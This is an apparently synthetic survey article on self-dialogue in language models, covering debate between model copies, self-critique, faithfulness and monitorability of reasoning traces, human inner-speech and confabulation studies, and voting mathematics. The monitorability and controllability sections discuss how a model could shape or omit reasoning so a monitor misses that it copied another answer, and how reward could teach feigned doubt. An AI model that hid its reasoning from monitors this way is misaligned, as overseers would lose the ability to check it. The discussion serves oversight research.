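# Self-dialogue in language models and its effect on the faithfulness and controllability of reasoning

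## What self-dialogue is and how its reasoning can be judged

In self-dialogue, copies or characters of one language model argue, criticise each other or take turns before the system gives an answer. Researchers took it up in 2023 to get better answers from a model without training it further. It also produces a long written record, which raises the question of whether that record shows why the system answered as it did.

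A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. A program picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Because the pick usually involves chance, the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Debate between identical copies depends on this variation, since without it they would start with the same answer and have no disagreement to discuss.

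The prompt is all the text the model receives before it starts to write: standing instructions, the user's question, any documents, and any earlier messages the program adds. In the systems described here, a "copy" is a separate run of the same network with its own prompt. Copy A "reads" copy B when a program puts B's text into A's prompt.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its final answer. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in two steps. Given a question x, the model produces intermediate text z with probability p(z | x), and then an answer y with probability p(y | x, z). The same notation covers a debate, because z can be a plan, a critique or a message from another copy of the model. In this notation, z is part of the model's input when it writes y, but the notation doesn't specify how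 much of z the model uses. Much of the dispute about self-dialogue concerns this question.

### Four arrangements

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), which mostly uses three copies and two rounds, set the pattern for later work. In one example, two copies count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy makes an algebra mistake and gets 225, while the other gets the correct answer of 595. After reading both solutions, the first copy changes its answer to 560, and a round later to 595.

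The protocol varies between papers. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, take a majority vote over the last round's answers, and summarise the other copies' messages when they grow too long for the prompt. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, have all copies update simultaneously from the previous round's text, so two copies that disagree can swap answers and still disagree. Choi and colleagues also compare layouts in which each copy sees all the others' replies, each copy sees only some of them, or a central copy merges the replies and writes the update.

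In self-critique, a model revises its own answer but, unlike in debate, never produces a second answer independent of the first. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses three prompts with the same model. The first contains the task and produces a draft. The second contains the task, the draft and an instruction to give feedback that names a specific fault and a concrete remedy. The third contains the task, the draft, the feedback and an instruction to revise. If the loop continues, the program keeps every earlier draft and critique in the prompt so that the model can refer to its past mistakes. The loop stops after a fixed number of passes or when the feedback includes a signal that no more work is needed. In one example, the draft adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, the model criticizes this as slow and suggests the formula N(N+1)/2, and the revision uses the formula.

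Multi-persona prompting puts the whole conversation inside a single response. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*, instruct a model to list the participants a task calls for, have them offer what they know, and then have a lead persona draft an answer and collect criticism until every participant is satisfied. For a story that had to mention the last song on the singer Jay Chou's second album, the model created a Jay Chou fan persona, which supplied the title and later checked that the story contained it. The personas are less separate than the copies in a debate, because the model writes each persona's lines with all the earlier lines in its context, so none of them answers independently. The two methods can also be combined, as when Du and colleagues tried giving their separate copies roles such as professor, doctor and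 mathematician.

Models can also produce dialogue without being prompted to. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, examined traces from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to reason at length before answering. They used another language model to label four conversational behaviours: posing a question and then answering it, shifting to another viewpoint, setting viewpoints in conflict, and reconciling them. While rewriting a sentence, DeepSeek-R1 generated a wording followed by the objection "Wait, that's not a word." The division into voices is the analyst's interpretation, since the text has no labelled speakers and a single run of the model produced all of it.

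"Debate" has an older meaning in AI safety that is easy to confuse with this one. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a procedure in which AI systems argue before a human judge. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguishes debate for oversight from debate for answer generation. In the first, competing arguments help a judge assess an answer they might be unable to produce or check alone. In the second, here called peer debate, the participants revise their own answers to improve the joint result. Experiments therefore have to test whether the judge decides better in oversight debate and whether the group decides better in peer debate. Success at one is weak evidence about the other, because an argument that helps an outsider spot a mistake may not help a copy that has just made it. Some systems have features of both. Li, Yu and colleagues describe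 one in which an affirmative copy and a negative copy rebut each other, and a third copy, acting as judge, reads the full transcript and gives the answer.

### One question through a three-copy debate

Suppose a user pastes in a museum notice with three rules. The museum closes at 17:00. On the first Sunday of each month it closes one hour earlier. Last admission is 45 minutes before closing. The user wants to know the latest time to enter on the first Sunday in March. The correct answer is 15:15.

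The program runs three copies, A, B and C. Each copy receives the question, its own previous reply and the others' previous replies, as in *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026).

| Stage | Text in each copy's prompt | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Notice and question | 16:15 | 15:15 | 16:15 |
| Round 1 | Notice, question, the copy's own opening reply, the other two opening replies, a request to update | 15:15 | 15:15 | 16:15 |
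| Round 2 | Notice, question, the copy's own round 1 reply, the other two round 1 replies, a request to update | 15:15 | 15:15 | 15:15 |

In the first round, A writes, "Closing is at 17:00, and 45 minutes before that is 16:15." C makes the same mistake in different words. B writes, "On the first Sunday closing moves to 16:00, so last admission is 15:15." A vote at this point would give the user the wrong time.

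For round 1, the program adds the other two solvers' replies to each solver's prompt, next to the solver's own, followed by a line such as "Use the other solvers' answers as advice, check them, and give an updated answer." A writes, "On rereading the notice, I see that first Sundays have an earlier closing. The answer is 15:15." B keeps its answer. C stays at 16:15 and remarks that another solver agrees. A's opening reply did agree, but A is changing its answer at the same time as C writes this.

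In round 2, C receives two replies that give 15:15 and switches to that answer. The program then counts three votes for 15:15. The user sees "15:15", perhaps with a sentence of explanation that one of the copies wrote at the end. The user does not see the nine replies behind that answer, which are kept only if the operator logs them.

### Accuracy, groundedness, faithfulness and monitorability

Accuracy is whether the final answer is correct. The museum system is accurate here, and an examiner can confirm that without reading the transcript.

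Groundedness is the degree to which the supplied evidence supports written claims. If B had written that museums in this city always stop admissions at 15:15 in winter, its answer would have been accurate but its reason ungrounded, because the notice contains no such rule. A's opening reply has the opposite problem, since the closing time and the 45 minutes both come from the notice but A left out the rule that mattered. Fluent prose makes this sort of failure hard to notice. In a software case from *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a jury of language models accepted a coherent account of a security flaw that the code could not have had.

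Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. Li and colleagues set a demanding standard for it in the same paper. The content of a reasoning step must be present in the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and must contribute causally to the output. A's round 1 sentence about rereading the notice is accurate and grounded, but it may still be unfaithful. Suppose an experimenter changes B's reply so that it ends in 14:30 with no reason given. If A then moves to 14:30 and again credits a careful rereading, the rereading probably didn't move A in the original run either. A's opening reply could be perfectly faithful even though its answer was wrong, because it may describe exactly the subtraction that led to that answer.

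Part of a debate's record is faithful by construction. The program chose 15:15 by counting votes, so the list of votes fully explains the group's answer. But a reader can't be sure from the transcript why each copy voted as it did, which is usually what they want to know.

Monitorability is how well a monitor, whether a person or another model, can detect a target behaviour from the text it sees, compared with a baseline. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes it from faithfulness and from consistency between the trace and the final output. The main danger the paper names is reasoning that is illegible or encoded, or that the model never writes down. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions, including that the trace must give a monitor information it could not get from the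 system's actions alone.

Suppose a monitor has to detect when a copy adopts another's answer without checking it. A baseline monitor that sees only "15:15" can do no better than guess. A monitor with all nine replies might catch A, even if A's own account of the change is unfaithful, because A's answer changed straight after B's text arrived and A's wording follows B's. The monitor might also miss the behaviour when A's account is faithful. A might write, truthfully, "I am taking B's answer because B sounds sure", but the monitor might be too weak to detect this, or someone might have condensed the transcript into a summary first. Li and colleagues sort what an observer may see into four tiers: internal activations, the raw trace, a processed trace such as a summary, and the explanation shown to the user. Each step away from the activations can remove something a monitor needs. Catching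 A once is not enough to call the system monitorable, because the monitor must beat the baseline's success rate on cases it was not tuned on.

### Two senses of control

"Controllable reasoning" can mean two different things, and for safety they pull in different directions.

Chain-of-thought controllability is a model's ability to shape its own reasoning trace on instruction. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) describes tests that give a model a problem and a simple rule for its trace, such as avoiding a certain word, reasoning in French, or ending with a set phrase. A model that can keep the word "Sunday" out of its trace while working out the museum's Sunday hours might also be able to leave out the fact that it copied B, or give an innocent reason instead. A low score is therefore reassuring for monitoring, but only partly, since a model might still shape its trace for reasons that the test instructions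 don't bring out.

*ReasonIF* (2025), a benchmark of the same ability, takes the opposite view and treats the ability as desirable, on the grounds that traces are easier to audit and debug when they follow the user's instructions. Both views are reasonable. A trace in the required format is convenient for an auditor, but a model with something to hide could use the same skill to leave it out.

Steerability is the ability of the operator, the person or firm that sets up the system, to change the system's behaviour predictably through roles, instructions or direct changes to the model's activations. Du and colleagues, for instance, lengthened their debates with prompts that made the copies slower to give up their own solutions. High steerability is generally welcome, but a claim that a system has it means little unless it specifies which behaviour the operator can change. Qian assigned friendly,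 neutral or hostile tones to models discussing opinion questions, and the tone affected their reported agreement far more than their positions. The operator of the museum system could likewise instruct C to criticise every proposal and get objections in every round without changing C's vote.

### Two rival predictions

Du and colleagues expected dialogue to expose errors because copies of a model that make different mistakes would give conflicting answers, and the conflict would prompt each copy to check the others' steps and reject the weak ones. They point to cases where every copy started with a wrong answer but the group still reached the right one, which a vote on the initial answers could not have done.

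The rival prediction is that dialogue produces more justifications for an answer already chosen. A copy reads the other replies, chooses an answer, and then writes an argument for it. Batra and colleagues conclude something similar about many of the revisions they studied. If the prediction is right, further rounds lengthen the transcript and strengthen the agreement but add little checking, and three arguments that agree may reflect only one decision.

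The museum transcript fits either account, because A's sentence about rereading the notice would appear whether or not A reread it. Choosing between the accounts therefore requires experiments. If the error-exposing account is correct, debate should beat independent reflection, a control in which the same copies answer again for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's responses. Copies should also move from wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse. If the justifying account is correct, an experimenter who stops a copy just after it has read the others' responses, before it writes anything, should often find that its answer has already changed.

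Both accounts can also be partly true. Batra and colleagues distinguish the reasoning a copy reads from the reasoning it writes. B's argument about the early closing might have changed A's answer, and for a good reason, while the paragraph A then wrote played no part in the change. The debate would then have corrected an error, but A's paragraph should not be taken as a record of how A decided.

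## Human evidence: inner speech, arguing with oneself and confabulation

People also talk to themselves before they answer, and psychologists have studied this for about a century. Encouragingly, they have found that self-directed speech helps with certain tasks, and that writing out both sides of a dispute changes what people write next. But in other experiments, people sincerely give reasons for their choices that cannot be the real ones. Anyone who argues by analogy from human thought to language models has to account for both sets of findings.

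### Conversation turned inward

Young children talk aloud to themselves while they play or solve a puzzle. Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist who worked in the 1920s and 1930s, thought this was a stage on the way to silent thought. Jean Piaget had earlier taken it as a sign that children could not yet adapt their speech to a listener. In Vygotsky's account, a caregiver first guides a child through a task with words, the child then says similar words aloud without the caregiver, and eventually says them silently. Psychologists call the spoken stage private speech and the silent stage inner speech.

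John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, held that speech simply gets quieter until nobody can hear it. Vygotsky argued instead that speech drops whatever the thinker already knows, leaving something like notes, and that single words take on private associations. *Inner Speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015) gives the example of "interview", which can stand for an appointment and also for the worry and preparation that go with it. The review finds good support for the outline of Vygotsky's theory. Private speech is close to universal and peaks in frequency at around age five. In some studies children use more of it on harder tasks, and adults continue to use it.

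Most relevant to self-dialogue is the distinction that Charles Fernyhough, who co-wrote that review, draws between monologic inner speech, a comment or command with no reply expected, and dialogic inner speech, in which one point of view answers another. Fernyhough describes dialogic thinking as keeping an "open slot" for an answering perspective, which an absent friend, a critic or the thinker's own second thoughts can fill. Oleś, Brinthaupt and colleagues (2020), in *Types of Inner Dialogues and Functions of Self-Talk*, similarly distinguish self-talk, such as "Try again", from inner dialogue, such as when a man imagines asking his wife for a divorce, supplies her likely reply and then reconsiders.

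Fernyhough also distinguishes expanded inner speech, which keeps the turn-taking of a real conversation, from condensed inner speech, in which the viewpoints are present together and barely put into words. In his model, people use the condensed form by default and shift to the expanded one under stress or when a problem is difficult. If that is right, even a perfect recording of the inner voice would miss much of human self-dialogue, because it never becomes sentences.

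Estimates of how common inner speech is depend on how researchers ask. In questionnaires given to students, 77.2% of responses indicated at least some experience of dialogic inner speech. In one early study, students interrupted at random moments by a beeper reported an interior monologue about three quarters of the time. A more careful method, which trains people to describe only the instant before the beep, puts inner speech at 20–25% of moments, which suggests that people are not very good at reporting even whether they were talking to themselves.

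It is also unclear why inner speech should help, since speakers already know what they are telling themselves. Fernyhough and Borghi raise this problem in *Inner speech as language process and cognitive tool* and answer that language can regulate behaviour as well as carry information, as when a caregiver's instruction keeps a child on task. The same problem arises with identical copies of a model. In the museum example, every copy had the whole notice in its prompt, so B's message gave A no new fact about the opening hours. It could still have helped by drawing attention to a rule that A had skipped.

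### Blocking the inner voice

Most experiments on the uses of inner speech work by preventing it. A participant does the main task while repeating something like the days of the week aloud, a technique called articulatory suppression. As Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan explain in *Verbal interference paradigms*, a drop in performance counts as evidence that the main task uses language. Because doing any two things at once is hard, a control group usually does the main task while tapping a foot or a rhythm.

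The clearest results on inner speech concern working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch's standard model, sounds held in a short-term store fade within one or two seconds unless a rehearsal process, much like inner speech, refreshes them. Inner speech helps here only by repeating words, and people who cannot rehearse remember fewer of them.

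Task-switching experiments support a similar conclusion. Emerson and Miyake asked people to alternate between arithmetic rules such as adding and subtracting. Articulatory suppression slowed the switches and foot tapping did not, but the harm shrank when the display showed which rule to use. In a follow-up by Miyake and colleagues, the cue was either a full word, such as SHAPE, or only its first letter. Suppression increased the switching delay only with the single letter, so inner speech was probably supplying the missing word. *Developmental changes in using verbal self-cueing in task-switching situations* adds that most studies find a general slowdown whenever two tasks are mixed, rather than an extra delay at the moment of switching, which again suggests that inner speech keeps the instructions in mind.

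The evidence is weaker for planning. The usual test is the Tower of London, in which a person moves rings between poles to match a pattern. Suppression hurt children's performance in one study, though the effect was linked to their habit of talking aloud only when the experimenters told them to plan ahead. Among adults, one experiment found that suppression led to more moves, and another found no effect. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough point out that the puzzle is mainly spatial, so words may not be the best tool for it. They also report that verbal interference generally harms logical reasoning no more than spatial interference does, even when the problems are stated in words.

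None of this isolates dialogue, because reciting the days of the week blocks rehearsal, monologue and inner argument all at once, and a drop in performance cannot show which of them mattered. Petrolini, Jorba and Vicente (2020), in *The Role of Inner Speech in Executive Functioning Tasks*, conclude that inner speech is a core part of verbal working memory and mostly just an aid elsewhere. They also say it is unclear whether talking to oneself in any form improves control, or only a particular form does. In some cases, even the link to language is doubtful. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* describes a case in which verbal interference, but not tapping, seemed to disrupt reasoning about other people's false beliefs. When later experimenters made the two distracting tasks equally hard, both disrupted it.

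Comparing people leads to the same uncertainty. Nedergaard and Lupyan, in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, tested 46 adults who reported little inner speech and 47 who reported a lot. The first group did worse at verbal memory and at judging rhymes, but showed no clear deficit in switching between tasks. (A commentary, *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts the results and disputes the conclusion that some people have no inner speech whatever.)

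There is a little evidence on whether the form of inner speech matters. In one experiment, people who silently asked themselves "Will I...?" before a set of anagrams solved them better than people who told themselves "I will...". However, the experimenters could not check whether anyone had followed the instruction, and the study measured motivation as much as thought.

### Writing both sides

Zavala and Kuhn (2017) came closer to testing self-debate in *Solitary Discourse Is a Productive Activity*. They gave 60 undergraduates a list of a troubled city's problems and the promises of two candidates for mayor. Half the students, chosen at random, wrote a dialogue between two television commentators, Chuck and Doug, who backed different candidates. The other half wrote an essay on the candidates' merits. Everyone then wrote a script for a two-minute television talk in favour of their preferred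 candidate.

The dialogues contained an average of 9.33 ideas, compared with 6.67 in the essays. Of the 30 writers in each group, 25 dialogue writers compared the candidates across several issues at once, but only 9 essay writers did. The television scripts are better evidence, because by then both groups had the same task. The scripts were about equally long, but the former dialogue writers mentioned more city problems (2.07 against 1.23) and more of the candidates' proposals (3.53 against 2.27). Only 20% of the former dialogue writers made a claim with no support at all, compared with 60% of the former essay writers.

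The experimenters also read the students two conflicting histories of a fictional war and asked why the accounts differed. Eight essay writers, but no dialogue writers, mostly treated this as a matter of fact that someone could settle with certainty. Zavala and Kuhn acknowledge that the groups may have differed from the start, since nobody took this test beforehand. They also accept that the dialogue task may simply have been more fun.

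The instructions also differed. They told the dialogue group that Chuck and Doug were evenly matched experts and asked students to write the best-argued debate they could. The essay group got no such encouragement, so being told to argue well may explain some of the gap.

The main limitation for the question of whether self-dialogue improves reasoning or justification, though, is the outcome measure. Neither candidate was the right answer, and the students' speeches for the side they already favoured became more persuasive, with more specifics, more comparisons and more criticism of the opponent. The students may well have understood the election better too, but a student who had picked the worse candidate would also have made a better case for her.

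### A second guess from the same head

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked whether one person could imitate a crowd by making two numerical guesses and averaging them. Averaging helps when the guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the true value is 100, guesses of 110 and 120 average to 115, which is no more accurate, on average, than picking one of them at random. Guesses of 110 and 80 average to 95, which is closer than either guess.

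Write e₁ and e₂ for the errors of the two guesses, counted as positive in the direction in which the first guess was wrong. The average beats the first guess whenever

−3e₁ < e₂ < e₁.

The average of two guesses can be more accurate than the first guess alone even when the second is almost three times as far from the truth, provided the two err in opposite directions. If they err in the same direction, the second must be closer to the truth than the first.

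Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students at the University of Basel to date 40 historical events from the 16th to the 19th century. Later, 51 of them simply guessed again. The other 50 saw their first guesses and were told to assume each guess was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and give an alternative. Herzog and Hertwig called this second procedure dialectical bootstrapping.

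| Averaged with the first guess | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Guesses on opposite sides of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| A plain second guess | 0.3 | 7.9% |
| A deliberately opposed second guess | 4.1 | 13.6% |
| Another student's first guess | 7.1 | 17.6% |

On these figures, contradicting oneself improved accuracy about half as much as consulting someone else did. It made 36 of the 50 students more accurate and 12 less accurate.

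*Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments* (White and Antonakis, 2013) challenged the advantage over a plain second guess. Students in the plain group had repeated their first answer exactly on about 20% of the dates, compared with under 1% in the other group, and averaging two identical answers does not reduce the error. Herzog and Hertwig had taken each student's median gain over the 40 dates, which was exactly zero for 29 of the 51 students in the plain group, even though averaging had helped them on some dates. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. By that measure, the typical error fell by 5.1 years in both groups.

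In *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) replied that people really are reluctant to change their answers, and that there is no reason to exclude this reluctance from a measure of accuracy. They conceded, however, that the advantage of this instruction depends on the measure. Averaging two guesses still helps, but it is unsettled whether people need to argue with themselves to get that benefit.

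The experimenters, rather than the students, averaged the guesses. The opposed guesses alone were not reliably more accurate than the first ones, so there is little sign that arguing with themselves improved the students' opinions. This looks more like polling several copies of a model than like having them debate. The comparison with polling is also imperfect, because most debate systems take a vote instead of an average. If two copies answered the museum question with 14:15 and 16:15, their average would be the correct 15:15, but a vote between them could only pick a wrong time.

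### Sincere reasons that are not the cause

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people often cannot observe why they do things. In one study, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually all denied it.

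Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation explain their choice by applying a common-sense theory of what usually makes someone prefer a pair of stockings, such as the knit or the feel, rather than by looking inward. As evidence, they showed that outsiders who read a description of an experiment often gave the same explanations as the people who had taken part in it. Such an explanation is a confabulation, meaning that it is sincere and plausible but does not describe the real cause.

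The stocking study leaves doubt about individuals, since any one shopper might really have been judging the knit. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) removed much of that doubt in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it.

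Participants noticed the switch at the time on only 13% of these trials. On most of the others, they defended a choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually picked wore none. Explanations for swapped and unswapped photographs did not differ reliably in how emotional, specific or certain they were, so a listener would have had little basis for telling them apart from the explanation alone.

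The researchers named this effect choice blindness. Their experiment offers a way to test people's explanations. They knew which face each person had chosen, presented the other one as the choice, and checked whether the explanation fit the real choice or the false one. Experiments that alter a model copy's messages, or cut its reasoning short and demand an answer, use similar logic. Choice blindness doesn't show that people's reasons are always false. Some participants still described the face they had originally preferred, and a quick choice between strangers' faces matters less than most decisions.

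### Reasoning as a tool for persuasion

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed that reasoning evolved mainly for argument, so that people could persuade others and avoid being taken in by them. An arguer needs support for a position already held, so on this theory looking for favourable evidence is how reasoning normally works. A listener needs to reject bad arguments, so the theory predicts that people will judge others' arguments more strictly than their own.

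The theory therefore predicts that groups whose members disagree will reason much better than individuals. In a standard puzzle, people must work out which of four cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Roughly one in ten students solves it when working alone. When David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) let students discuss it in small groups, about three quarters of the groups solved it.

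The prediction is worse for a person arguing alone, who, with no opponent to object, will produce reasons for their first answer, accept them too easily and end up more confident. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson and colleagues tested whether people accept their own reasons too easily. Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote down their arguments, then judged arguments that supposedly came from other people, one of which was their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected it, and they were more likely to reject it when it was invalid.

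Probably the most useful human result for anyone designing self-critique is that people who had let a bad argument pass could catch it once it seemed to come from someone else. Multi-agent debate does something similar when a program presents one model copy's text to another copy as the work of "another solver". Only tests on models can show whether the label has the same effect on them.

Zavala and Kuhn's results do not contradict the theory. Mercier and Sperber held that people seldom argue the other side unprompted, not that they are unable to, and the Chuck and Doug task required it. Arguing with real opponents also has drawbacks. Kuhn, Bruun and Geithner (2024) note that group loyalty and emotional commitment make people resist ideas that come from others, and ask whether there is a productive middle ground between private reflection and live exchange. An imagined opponent might provide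 one, as long as the thinker gives that opponent strong arguments.

### Carrying the idea over to models

Some recent work explicitly connects inner speech to language models. Kim and colleagues, who found conversational patterns in models' reasoning traces, draw on research on inner speech. The philosopher Cameron Buckner doubts that a language model by itself is a good candidate for a mind. Buckner's draft essay *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* proposes using one as the inner speech of a larger system with separate parts for perception, memory and action.

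His clearest example is Inner Monologue, a robot system that Google researchers built in 2022. A language model writes a plan, a vision system describes the scene in words, and a detector reports whether each action worked. The model reads all of this text in one shared prompt before it writes the next step. When the robot failed to lift a block and the prompt included a hint that the block was too heavy, the model proposed finding a lighter one. The text was useful there, but much of it contained information from outside the model. Copies of a model that debate a fixed question without tools or new documents get no such information, so we can infer little about them from the robot's success.

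Buckner also discusses a study by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) that complicates the comparison. They trained models to write meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, before answering. The models reached 94–100% accuracy on two artificial tasks that they could not solve without the filler. Each extra dot gives the network another round of computation, and the models had learned to use it. So extra text can improve an answer even when its words have no bearing on the problem. Buckner suggests, more speculatively, that "ums" and pauses may likewise give people more time to think.

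Musat, Tolins and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) go further than Buckner. In *Position*, they argue that good private reasoning comes from internalised social interaction, in models as in the children Vygotsky studied. They want developers to train models on conversations in which the participants disagree, find the misunderstanding and repair it. As evidence, they cite Collaborative Reasoner, a 2025 project in which training on such exchanges brought gains up to 29% higher than solitary reasoning did.

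That result concerns training and does not carry over to copies that only exchange messages before answering. Musat and colleagues warn that in ordinary multi-agent debate, copies may agree with a confident error or grow more certain of their own, and that telling a model to act as a critic doesn't make it a good one. Vygotsky's theory gives a reason to expect this. The child learns to tie the shoe from a caregiver who already knows how, whereas a copy's partner has the same knowledge as the copy.

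The paper argues for its hypothesis without a new experiment, but says the hypothesis would be refuted if a model trained on solitary reasoning and one trained on disputes between agents did equally well on unfamiliar problems. Musat and colleagues also describe the main rival view, that inner dialogue helps only because it gives the model more computation. The filler experiment makes that view hard to dismiss. Independent reflection tests part of it, because the copies get the same number of rounds but don't converse.

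### Where the comparison breaks down

Copies of a model share their weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the network responds. Two people who disagree have usually lived different lives and remember different things. Two copies with the same prompt differ only by chance, so they are more like one student guessing twice than like two students. But a program can easily start a copy that has never seen the earlier answer, which is an advantage over a person, who can't forget a first guess on demand. The people who made opposed guesses in Herzog and Hertwig's study could see their first guesses.

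Human inner speech is one of several supports for memory, and it fades in seconds. Copies of a model have only the text as working memory, because nothing else passes between them. Buckner notes that if someone insults a chatbot and then deletes the insult from the prompt, the insult no longer has any effect. This makes models far easier to study than people, because an experimenter can edit a message and run the copy again, which no psychologist can do with a thought. The process still isn't transparent, because the network computes a great deal between one word and the next, and the row of dots shows that this hidden computation can solve the problem.

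Training puts a pressure on self-dialogue that has no close human equivalent, because developers can reward a model over a vast number of examples for text that readers find clear, careful or convincing. People also learn to give acceptable reasons, but nobody grades young children on how they talk to themselves, and nobody can adjust a person's inner speech directly. Musat and colleagues recommend rewarding the quality of the exchange itself, including how well the participants repair misunderstandings. This may produce better checking if the reward also depends on reaching correct answers. But a model rewarded mainly for how the exchange reads could learn to feign doubts and resolve them without changing its answer.

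### What to expect from models

The human findings suggest that sampling several answers from one model should already provide part of the benefit of a debate, and that an instruction to disagree may add little more. Debate should also lead to more comparisons and replies to objections in the final explanation, whether or not the answer improves. People who judge such a system by the quality of its arguments are therefore likely to overrate it. If models resemble Johansson's participants, readers will not be able to tell from an explanation's detail and confidence whether it is true.

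The confabulation studies do not predict how often a model's account of itself will be wrong. The analogy is also weak in one respect, because the shoppers and the people with the photographs gave their reasons after choosing, so those reasons could not have affected the choice. A model's reasoning trace can affect its answer, because it is part of the input that produces the answer. The studies therefore apply most directly to explanations that a model writes after its answer is fixed. In a debate, it is hard to tell when that happens, and some copies' answers may be fixed before they start writing their reply.

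## Theory: what copies of one model can gain by talking

When people averaged two of their own guesses, the result was more accurate because some of their errors cancelled out. Voting among copies of a model can bring a similar gain without conversation, so the theory of debate starts with what voting achieves alone.

### Voting and shared mistakes

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of three copies is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. A majority of five is right 68.3% of the time. But if each copy is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, because voting makes the model's more frequent answer more likely to be chosen. If the model fails to apply the museum's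 first-Sunday rule more often than it applies it, extra voters make the wrong answer, 16:15, more likely to win.

When there are more than two options, the right answer can win a vote even if each copy gives it less than half the time. Choi and colleagues prove that a large enough group will almost always pick the right answer if each copy is more likely to give it than any single wrong one, for example 40% against two wrong answers at 30% each. Their guarantee is weak for the small groups that people actually run. For three copies that are each right 60% of the time, their small-group formula gives a lower bound of 5.8% on the success rate, but the true rate is 64.8%.

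Copies of one model also tend to fail on the same questions, because they share their weights. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, express the cost as a number of effective independent voters:

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Here N is the number of copies and r is the correlation between their correctness, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The formula comes from the variance of the share of copies that are right. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (N − 1)r, which has the same effect as dividing the number of copies by that factor.

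| Correlation r | 3 copies | 5 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The number of effective voters can never exceed 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.5 a hundred copies are worth about two.

The formula measures how steady a vote is, not how accurate it is. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time on the easy half of its questions and 30% of the time on the hard half, its average accuracy is 60%. The correlation across questions is 0.375, so by the formula three copies count as 1.7 voters. But a majority vote of three is right on 97.2% of the easy questions and only 21.6% of the hard ones, which averages 59.4%, slightly worse than a single copy.

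Liu and colleagues point out that debate can further raise the correlation between copies' answers, because the copies read more of the same text with each round. A vote among the copies may therefore become less useful even if each copy improves.

### Belief as a tally

To isolate what conversation adds, Choi and colleagues describe each copy's belief as a tally with some number of counts for every possible answer. The chance that a copy gives an answer equals that answer's share of the counts. When the copy reads other copies' answers, it adds one count for each. (Formally the tally defines a Dirichlet distribution, from which the copy draws its answer probabilities before it draws an answer, but this extra step does not change the overall chances.)

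A copy with 6 counts for the right answer and 4 against it has a belief of 0.6 in that answer. Suppose it reads the answers of two peers with the same counts.

| Peers' answers | Probability | New tally | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.36 | 8 for, 4 against | 0.667 |
| One right | 0.48 | 7 for, 5 against | 0.583 |
| Both wrong | 0.16 | 6 for, 6 against | 0.5 |

Weighting each new belief by its probability gives 0.24 + 0.28 + 0.08 = 0.6, which is where the copy started.

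The same thing happens with any numbers. Let the tally hold S counts, with a share p for the right answer, and let the copy read n answers.

1. The new total is S + n, whatever the peers say.
2. The peers hold the same belief, so each of their answers is right with probability p. On average, pn of the new counts go to the right answer.
3. The right answer had pS counts before, so its expected new share is (pS + pn) / (S + n) = p.

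A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. The argument works again in the next round only if the copies still share one belief. Choi and colleagues ensure this by having each copy count its own last answer along with every other copy's, so all the copies add the same counts.

Individual debates can still change the copies' answers. Some settle on the right answer and some on the wrong one, and in this theory the changes balance out. A debate like the museum one, in which B persuades A and C of the correct answer, is offset by others in which A and C persuade B of a wrong one.

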